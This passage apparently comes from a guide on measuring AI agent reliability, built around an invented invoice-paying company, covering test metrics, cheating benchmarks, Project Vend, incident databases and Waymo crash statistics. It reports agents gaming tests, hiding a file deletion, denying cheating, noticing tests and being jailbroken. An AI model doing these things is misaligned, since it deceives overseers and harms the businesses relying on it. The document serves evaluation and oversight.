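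The rows do not add up to a total, because one fraud can use several permissions. A forged notice of new bank details exploits the edit permission once, and then the payment permission on every later invoice from that supplier. The agent would pay each of those invoices to the account in the supplier file, so comparing payments with the file would not reveal the fraud. The company would need to check the edit itself, for example by phoning the supplier on a number it already had.

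## Testing outcomes before release

The invented company now knows what its agent could damage. Tests before release should help it estimate how often that damage would happen. Developers usually report the results of such tests as an average success rate, the share of test tasks the agent completes, but this number leaves out much of what the company needs to know.

Suppose the company tests two candidate agents on ten kinds of invoice, five times each. Agent A handles eight kinds correctly every time and always fails on the other two, which are credit notes and invoices that cover several purchase orders. Agent B handles each kind correctly four times out of five. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the company could start using A right away by sending those two kinds to the clerk, while B might fail on any invoice. Averaging also gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent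 misfiles a cost category or sends $90,000 to a fraudster.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) replaces the single average with twelve metrics, grouped under four headings taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
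|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by type | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal success |
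| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to field names and data formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio after a rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
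| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | One minus the average severity of the tasks in which it does |

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *pₜ* is the share of runs of task *t* that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Agent A therefore scores a perfect 1. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

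A high score is not always an advantage. If the company ran B five times on each invoice before paying and took the majority answer, it would get the right answer about 94% of the time, provided the errors were independent. Repeating A would not improve its accuracy. The metric also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of it. An agent with 99% average success cannot score below 0.96, so the metric mainly distinguishes between agents with middling accuracy. And with only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average, not 0.

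Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 90% of invoices and states 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a clerk choose which invoices to check, because they are the same for correct and incorrect results.

The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the violations are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

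Severity is 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices and commits three low violations and one high one. Their average severity is 0.4375, so the agent scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.4375 = 0.9825. A second agent also handles 100 invoices and commits seven low violations, so it gets the same score, 1 − 0.07 × 0.25 = 0.9825. If each low violation costs $40 of staff time and the high one sends $90,000 to a fraudster, the first agent costs the company $90,120 and the second costs it $280.

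Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages only the other three dimensions, because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that did the most serious kind of harm in one task out of 100 would still have a safety score of 0.99, and including that number would raise most agents' averages. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint. This is right, but the safety score is itself an average, so the same objection applies to it. A company should look at the number of high-severity violations before the score.

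### What the measurements found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works on an airline's customer service desk, where it can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

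One study ran each task five times under identical conditions, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. It also reworded each task's instructions in five ways, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the tools' interfaces. After each task, the study asked the agent how confident it was. An AI judge then searched the logs for rules the agent had broken.

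Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although the models became much more accurate. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but take them in a different order. Most handled broken tools and altered formats well, but many had trouble when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

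The models' stated confidence became noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. The invoice company needs good discrimination because its agent has to recognise doubtful invoices and pass them to the clerk. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and their serious violations were rare. But the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern because the invoice agent does similar work.

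Agents also appeared better calibrated on the cleaned-up version of τ-bench. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task looks overconfident. A company that writes its own test should check the answer key before attributing poor results to the agent.

These findings come from one harness per benchmark, and the HarnessRisk results suggest that another harness could produce a different profile. They cover accidental faults and ordinary variation, not attacks. Readers found a mistake in the preprint's calculation of outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that version are unreliable. The general conclusion that reliability lags accuracy seems sound for these models, but the newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and developers have since released stronger ones.

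### Cheating by newer models

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

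The rates for 20 models differ enormously. These are nine of them:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A buyer can safely conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios. Smaller gaps are less reliable. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also changes with the test, since Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but that AI developers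 also pay it for private evaluations.

The 0.8% figure is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by 120,000 invoices and expect 960 cases of cheating a year. GPT-6.2 Astra would get the same score if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. The invoice company would then want to know whether its own work resembled that scenario.

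### What a clean record can prove

A company that gives an agent the same job every month needs it to succeed every time. All-of-k success is the probability that *k* runs all succeed. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting all-of-k success, and they count a run as a success only if it also leaves the stored records correct and causes no side effects. The chance that at least one of the eight runs succeeds is above 99.999%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can pick the best of eight drafts, but not to a company whose agent makes a payment in each run, because every payment takes effect.

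The 43% figure is also correct only if all tasks are equally hard. If failures are concentrated in certain tasks, the figure will be higher, up to 90%. For example, agents A and B both succeed in 80% of runs, but A's all-of-eight rate is 80% and B's is 17%.

Suppose now that the company runs *n* test invoices and none of them ends in a way that would have caused a loss. The true incident rate *q* may still be above zero, since the agent might have been lucky. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the company sets this chance at 5%:

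(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

q ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small.

3,000 clean runs are compatible with an incident rate of 0.1%, or 120 incidents a year. To claim a rate of no more than 0.02%, or 24 incidents a year, the company would need about 15,000 clean runs. "95% confidence" here means that an agent with exactly the claimed maximum rate would pass the test only one time in 20.

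If the company decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it will need about 23,700 runs to support the same claim. It can't decide this after seeing the failure, because a company that extends its test whenever the result is disappointing will pass bad agents more often than one time in 20. Repeating the same invoices doesn't help much. Ten runs on each of 300 invoices make 3,000 runs, but if the agent handles identical invoices identically, the company has tested only 300 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%.

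The method is nearly useless for the worst incidents. Showing that a disaster happens in no more than one invoice in a million would take three million test runs without one, as many invoices as the company handles in 25 years. The company can limit the damage from such an incident by lowering the bank's payment limit, which takes an afternoon.

### What can spoil the evidence

The company's agent edits bank details 300 times a year, so a random sample of 3,000 invoices would contain only seven or eight such edits. A clean result would provide almost no evidence about these edits, where one mistake can cost $300,000. If all 3,000 test cases were requests to change bank details, a clean result would put the upper limit on the incident rate for that task at 0.1%, or 0.3 incidents a year.

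Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failures are most likely or most informative. Qi and colleagues likewise want assessors to divide the possible situations into regions and give severe ones a larger share of the tests than they have in ordinary use. The raw failure rate then overstates the rate in ordinary use, so the company has to weight the failure rate for each type of invoice by that type's share of real work. If the agent fails on 2% of bank-detail requests and 0.05% of everything else, a test split evenly between the two would show a failure rate of about 1%. The rate in normal work would be about 0.055%, or 66 failures a year. The six involving bank details would probably account for most of the money lost.

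The test environment can also differ from the one in which the agent is deployed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, so a good result for an agent tested alone may not hold in a team.

Testers then have to decide whether each run succeeded. For 15,000 past invoices, software can compare the agent's payments with the correct ones. It is harder to tell whether the agent made an unauthorised search or misled a supplier, so testers increasingly ask a second AI model to judge the logs. If that judge catches only 80% of failures and reports none in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n). With 3,000 runs, that means up to 150 incidents a year instead of 120. If the judge also raises a false alarm on 1% of good runs, staff would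 have about 30 harmless logs to read for every 3,000 good runs.

Testers can estimate the share of failures a judge misses by giving it cases that people have already classified. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this with the AI monitor it used to find cheating in its tests of hacking skills, but the institute still treats its results as lower bounds. Ifeng (July 2026), a Chinese news site, gives rates of attempted cheating for five models, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable because they did not always admit it. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of cheating that its AI tool flagged, which removes false alarms but does not find the cases the tool missed.

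An automatic check on the final result can also be wrong. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the web for published answers. Strict instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but raised it in four models. The invoice company would face the same problem if its agent could find the past payment records during the test and copy the answers.

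*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat and uses software to detect when an agent takes one, so it needs no human or AI judges. This gives a trustworthy count of the planted cheats that agents use, but an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

The 3/n rule is less reliable against attackers, however many runs a company does, because it assumes a fixed failure rate. A fraudster looks for an invoice on which the agent fails and then sends more like it. Contests with prizes imitate this behaviour better than a fixed list of attacks does. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) held with UK AISI, people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 11.4% for the weakest model to 0.3% for the strongest. At 0.3%, an attacker has about a 95% chance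 of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries, and real attackers also learn from their failures. A company should report how many attempts its testers had and how much they knew about the defences. It should also assume that a determined attacker will eventually succeed, and limit what that attacker can gain.

A test also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. They look at the failures, adjust the prompt and test again, until the agent does well on those particular invoices. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. An agent that only just misses the required standard will pass one time in 20, but if the company tries five such versions, there is about a 23% chance that at least one passes. The company should set aside invoices that the developers never see and use them once, on the final version. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private to keep them out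 of models' training data. Rabanser and colleagues favour benchmarks that generate new variants each time. Qi and colleagues designed their safeguards from one model's failures and then, sensibly, tried them on 13 systems.

The hardest problem may be that a model can sometimes detect a test. Invented company names, overly tidy records or a bank that never declines anything might give the test away, and the model may then behave differently than it would in real work. It may do so without intending to deceive, because it may have learned in training that certain situations call for extra care. Running the same test more times doesn't solve this, since it only makes the estimate of test behaviour more precise. The company can use real invoices and copies of its real software, and later compare the agent's conduct in the test with its conduct at work, but these steps can't prove that the model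 didn't detect the test.

### Trials with real but limited stakes

Letting an agent do the real job where little is at stake partly solves the problem of unrealistic tests. In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs did this in Project Vend, an experiment in which an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose what to stock and set the prices, and it could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

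The shop lost money. After customers took a liking to metal cubes, Claudius sold them for less than they cost, and its largest loss followed a bulk purchase of them. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15, and for a while it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Claudius also discovered that its messages went through Slack, although its instructions called them email, so even a real shop can contain signs of an experiment.

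Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a customer database, a better browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and considers this one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

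Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the new agent. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

Customers could still manipulate the improved system. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, and an employee persuaded it that a colleague had been elected chief executive. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions, and they found ways to get free goods. Finding these problems was cheap. The trials in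 offices and newsrooms lost more than $1,000, according to the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025).

Project Vend is good evidence that a trial can uncover failures nobody thought to test for, such as the one involving onions. It is much weaker evidence about what fixed the shop's problems, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same period, while its employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. The trial's design helped limit the stakes, since Claudius had no access to a payment interface in the second phase and had to ask a person before buying anything.

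The invoice company could run its own trial in two stages. For the first six weeks, the agent prepares a payment for each of the 480 daily invoices, while the staff keep paying invoices as before and compare the results. This covers about 15,000 invoices at almost no risk. But the agent's decisions have no effect outside the company, so no fraudster can learn what it accepts.

In the next stage, the agent pays a tenth of the invoices by itself. The company gives it only invoices up to $500 and has the bank cap its payments at $24,000 a day, down from $2 million. At 48 invoices a day, the agent would need about 15 months to handle 15,000, and if the vendor replaces the model every three months, no version would handle more than about 3,000. Small payments may also attract less fraud than the $90,000 invoices the agent will eventually handle, so a clean record in this stage would be weak evidence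 for raising the limit that far.

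## Measuring outcomes in live use

Once the agent pays all 120,000 invoices a year, it has to deal with suppliers, fraudsters and software faults every working day. The company can learn a lot from how the agent handles them, but only if the company records the invoices that went well as well as those that went wrong.

### What to log

Pan and colleagues want a record of each task that lets someone reconstruct a failure later and check whether each safeguard worked. For the invented invoice agent, the log might look like this:

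| Item | What the company records | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and safeguards | Which failures belong to which version |
| Actions | Documents read, tool calls in order, changes to memory | Whether the agent skipped a required check |
| Permissions | Those the agent used, and requests the software refused | How much of its access the agent needs |
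| Human interventions | Who stopped or changed a payment, and why | Near misses |
| Outcome | Who received how much, and any loss | Incidents and their cost |
| Exposure | Invoices, tool calls and dollars handled, including all the successes | Rates |

Exposure is easy to leave out because nobody investigates an invoice that the agent processed correctly. Suppose five of six incidents involve scanned invoices. This is alarming if a tenth of all invoices are scans but unremarkable if most are, and the company can't tell which is true unless it logged the format of every invoice. For an agent that watches a network all day, hours might be a better unit of exposure.

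Software outside the agent's control should write the log, since an agent may report success after failing. Some failures are discovered late. A supplier might take 45 days to ask about a missing payment, so the company waits 60 days before counting an invoice as clean. It also asks suppliers for regular statements of what they have received, which can reveal wrong payments that nobody noticed.

In its first three months at full volume, the agent handles 30,000 invoices and fails on 30. A clerk who reviews the queued payments each afternoon stops 24 of the failures, and the other six cause losses. The 24 near misses give the company four times as many cases to learn from as the six incidents. The company should still count the two separately, because the agent's failure rate includes both, while the whole system's failure rate includes only the incidents.

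### What incident databases can support

Most public evidence about AI failures consists of accounts of what went wrong. Pan and colleagues use such accounts to classify the causes of failure but decline to estimate failure rates from them, because the accounts don't include how many similar tasks went well.

A raw count of incidents mixes three quantities, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their point can be written as a product:

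reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use triples, harm per use halves and the share reported doubles, the count triples although each use has become twice as safe.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely mainly on news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort about 1,000 news events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated stories. The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and it warns that the system may count late coverage of an old event as a new event. It changed its method in November 2024, so a trend across that date may partly reflect the change. The overview gives the average number of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

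Collection methods greatly affect the totals. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, drew 7,027 entries from the OECD monitor and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. A single entry can also cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase in cases must come from three entries that each summarised many cases, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

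News coverage also favours dramatic events, so a $1,500 payment to the wrong supplier is unlikely to be reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that underreporting will grow as AI becomes routine. Legal reporting duties are too limited to make up for this. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents, with New York's due to take effect in 2027. The two state laws apply to only a handful of frontier developers and cover only the most serious events.

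The databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. The invoice company could read about the PocketOS deletion and search its own files for stray access tokens. If the reports are accurate, the databases also give a minimum for total harm. They can't show that one agent is safer than another, or that agents are getting safer.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the most developed case of judging an autonomous system by its outcomes. US regulators require their operators to report crashes, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024:

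1. They took 1,692 federal crash records from all operators and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They discarded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash. They also dropped two with incomplete accounts. This left 736.
3. They read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159.
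4. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. They compared this rate with police-reported crashes over 222 billion human miles, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

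The result depends heavily on step 3. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all 372 would give about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human figure. That comparison would be unfair because operators had to report tiny scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers' judgements also look sensible, since the federal records mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of the others. Even so, the same fleet can look much safer or much more dangerous than people depending on what counts as a crash.

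Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty and had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined how much this matters, using crashes of driverless cars from several operators. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure rose to 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

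The cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one, so the study provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark. It adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and acknowledges that no comparison is perfect.

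Critics dispute both the data and the benchmark. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* points out that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company cites. This objection is weaker against the IIHS study, although that study also relies on Waymo's mileage. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that the average human driver is an easy standard because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that the safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver. The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare the cars with the drivers they would replace, while an engineer looking for avoidable crashes should use Koopman's standard.

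Researchers from Hunter College and the group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion to Waymo's, but later retracted their analysis because of problems with New York City's data and definitions. Their report had put Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries at 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). The Waymo figure was based on three crashes, and a count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. In one of the crashes, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Without that crash, the ratio would have been 1.

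Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often their cars crash. Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. For example, single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison covers every operator, but a fleet with a reassuring mix could still have a high crash rate.

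Jang used a language model to classify the operators' written accounts. Data on the point of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model classified only seven of these the same way, probably because the operators' framing influenced its output. The invoice company should therefore not let its agent, or the team responsible for the agent, write the only description of an incident.

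Software agents lack most of what made the Waymo study possible. No general rule requires companies to report agents' failures, no unit of work is as widely comparable as the mile, and few companies know how often their staff made the same mistakes. The invoice company can at least build its own human baseline by rechecking a sample of last year's payments, which staff made by hand, using the same definition of an incident for staff and agent. Counting every small slip by the agent but only the clerks' expensive ones would be the same error as counting all 372 Waymo incidents.

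### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most informative field study of agents so far. It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in other companies' products that use Anthropic's models.

New users of Claude Code let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining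 users look more trusting.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from other companies' products, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Averages like these provide little reassurance about a particular agent. The invoice agent, for example, makes an irreversible payment in about 5% of its consequential calls.

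Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did. The study also measures how people supervise agents but not how much money the agents lose, so it can't show that the growing trust is justified.

How often users interrupt an agent is an ambiguous sign of its trustworthiness. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but 7% of interruptions came from users who had already received enough help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the rate can also fall because of what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" without paying close attention. Pan and colleagues raise a similar problem with counting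 how often test drivers take over from self-driving cars, because the count leaves out dangerous driving that nobody interrupts.

Suppose the invoice clerk stops 24 bad payments in the first quarter and only 12 in the second. The agent may have improved, or the clerk may have become careless. To find out, the company adds 50 deliberately faulty payments to the queue each quarter and blocks them from reaching the bank. The clerk catches 40 of them in the first quarter and 20 in the second. The estimated number of real bad payments is 24 / 0.8 = 30 in the first quarter and 12 / 0.4 = 30 in the second. The agent hasn't improved, and the number of bad payments that get through has risen from six to 18. This calculation assumes that the planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones.

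### Updating the failure estimate

The invented company can now combine the first quarter's record with its pre-release tests. Before testing, it guessed that one invoice in 2,000 would cause an incident, and it gave this guess the same weight as data from 2,000 invoices. It writes the guess as a Gamma distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible incident rate is. In Gamma(a, b), *a* acts like a number of incidents and *b* like a number of invoices, and the average rate is a/b.

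The plausibility of a rate λ under this distribution is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of *k* incidents in *n* invoices is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives another Gamma distribution, so updating only takes addition:

Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + k, b + n)

| Evidence | Distribution | Average incidents a year | 90% interval |
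|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | Gamma(1, 2,000) | 60 | 3 to 180 |
| After 3,000 clean tests | Gamma(1, 5,000) | 24 | 1 to 72 |
| After 6 incidents in 30,000 live invoices | Gamma(7, 35,000) | 24 | 11 to 41 |

The average stays at 24 because the live rate, six in 30,000, happens to match the estimate from the tests. But the interval is narrower, so the company can now plan for around 40 incidents a year as a bad case, whereas before live use it could not rule out 70. The interval describes the underlying rate, so the count in any one year will vary somewhat more.

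The update assumes that the tests resemble live work. If the test invoices were tidier than real ones, the company should give them less weight. If each test counts a fifth as much, the 3,000 tests count as 600, and the estimate before live use rises from 24 incidents a year to 46. Once the live invoices are included, the estimate is about 26 instead of 24, so the assumption matters much less.

### When failures cluster

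Incidents often come in groups, for example when one fraudster attacks several suppliers' accounts in a week. Related incidents provide less information about the underlying rate than the same number of independent ones.

Pan and colleagues measure clustering with a dispersion factor, φ, which compares how much monthly counts vary with how much they would vary if events were independent. A φ of 1 means no sign of clustering. In their records of self-driving cars dropping out of autonomous mode, φ was about 1.1 for Cruise, 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI. Multiplying the standard errors by √φ changed one of their conclusions. Waymo's dropout rate per mile had appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but after the correction the trend was indistinguishable from zero.

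The invoice company can make a rough correction by dividing its live counts by φ. If φ is 3, then six incidents in 30,000 invoices count as two in 10,000, and the update gives Gamma(3, 15,000). The average is still 24 incidents a year, but the interval widens from 11–41 to about 7–50. Three months of data is too little to estimate φ well, so the company should also check whether the six incidents had a common cause.

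### Risk indicators and drift

Six incidents a quarter are too few to give much warning when something changes. Banks therefore track key risk indicators, which are measures that tend to move before losses do. Pan and colleagues list signals that could serve this purpose for agents, such as a jump in tool errors, longer sequences of actions, and attempts to make destructive calls. The invented company chooses five indicators:

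| Indicator | Usual level | Alarm | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to suppliers' bank details | 1.2 a working day | 6 in a day | A fraud campaign |
| Tool calls per invoice | 20 | Weekly average above 25 | A failing tool that the agent keeps retrying |
| Attempts to use a blocked permission | None | 1 | Hidden instructions in an invoice |
| Invoices passed to the clerk | 3% | Below 1% or above 6% | The agent no longer recognises doubtful invoices, or a new format confuses it |
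| Planted errors the clerk catches | 80% | Below 60% | An overloaded clerk |

The company has to set each alarm threshold by weighing wasted investigations against late discovery. If edits to bank details arrive independently, an alarm set at six edits in a day would go off by chance about once every three years, and one set at five would go off by chance about twice a year. The company should also stop using indicators that don't help predict incidents, such as a tool-call count that never rises before one.

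Slow changes are harder to notice. Even if nobody changes the agent, its surroundings can drift as suppliers adopt new formats and fraudsters learn what works. A running total can detect this drift sooner than separate monthly checks. The company usually finds about 10 failures a month, including near misses. Each month it adds the number found, subtracts 14, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 10. Seventeen failures in one month could be bad luck, but three months with 17, 18 and 19 failures give totals of 3, 7 and 12, so the alarm sounds in the third month. Clustering causes false alarms here too.

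To find the cause, the company also runs the same 200 stored invoices through the agent every week. If the agent starts to fail on these, something in the system has changed, perhaps a tool or the vendor's model. If it handles them as well as before while live failures rise, the incoming invoices have probably changed. The company can then respond in proportion to the problem. Pan and colleagues suggest responses ranging from extra logging, to pausing the agent and asking a person to confirm its actions, to isolating the system.

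### When a new version resets the record

After a change to the system, the company can give its old record less weight by dividing both numbers in the Gamma distribution by the same amount. Dividing by seven turns Gamma(7, 35,000) into Gamma(1, 5,000), the distribution the company had before live use. The average is still 24 incidents a year, but the interval is again 1 to 72.

How much of the record to keep depends on how much of the system the change affects. After a change of model, it might be a seventh or less. If the company gives the agent a new permission, it should keep the record for existing tasks, provided tests show that the agent performs them as before, and start a new record for the task the permission allows. Using the agent in a wider range of conditions also requires new evidence, as Waymo's different results in Phoenix and San Francisco suggest.

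Giving the old record less weight makes the estimate less certain but not worse, so it won't show whether the new version is more dangerous. The company should therefore run several thousand past invoices through both versions in a sandbox and review every case where they act differently. If the versions disagree on 40 of 5,000 invoices, staff can read all 40 in a day. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, but the old record already includes those.

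The company waits 60 days for complaints, so if the vendor replaces the model every three months, the company won't have a complete record of one version until two months after the next has replaced it. It could ask the vendor to keep each version available for longer, but it would then get safety improvements later.

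## Estimating how large the losses could be

The invented company now expects its agent to cause about 24 incidents a year. Before it decides how much money to set aside, it needs to know what those incidents might cost in total, both in an average year and in a very bad one.

### Simulating a year of losses

Banks and insurers estimate such totals with the loss distribution approach, which combines a distribution for the yearly frequency of incidents with one for their severity. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) gives the easiest way to carry it out:

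1. Draw a number of incidents for one year.
2. Draw a cost for each incident.
3. Add up the costs.
4. Repeat many times and look at the spread of the yearly totals.

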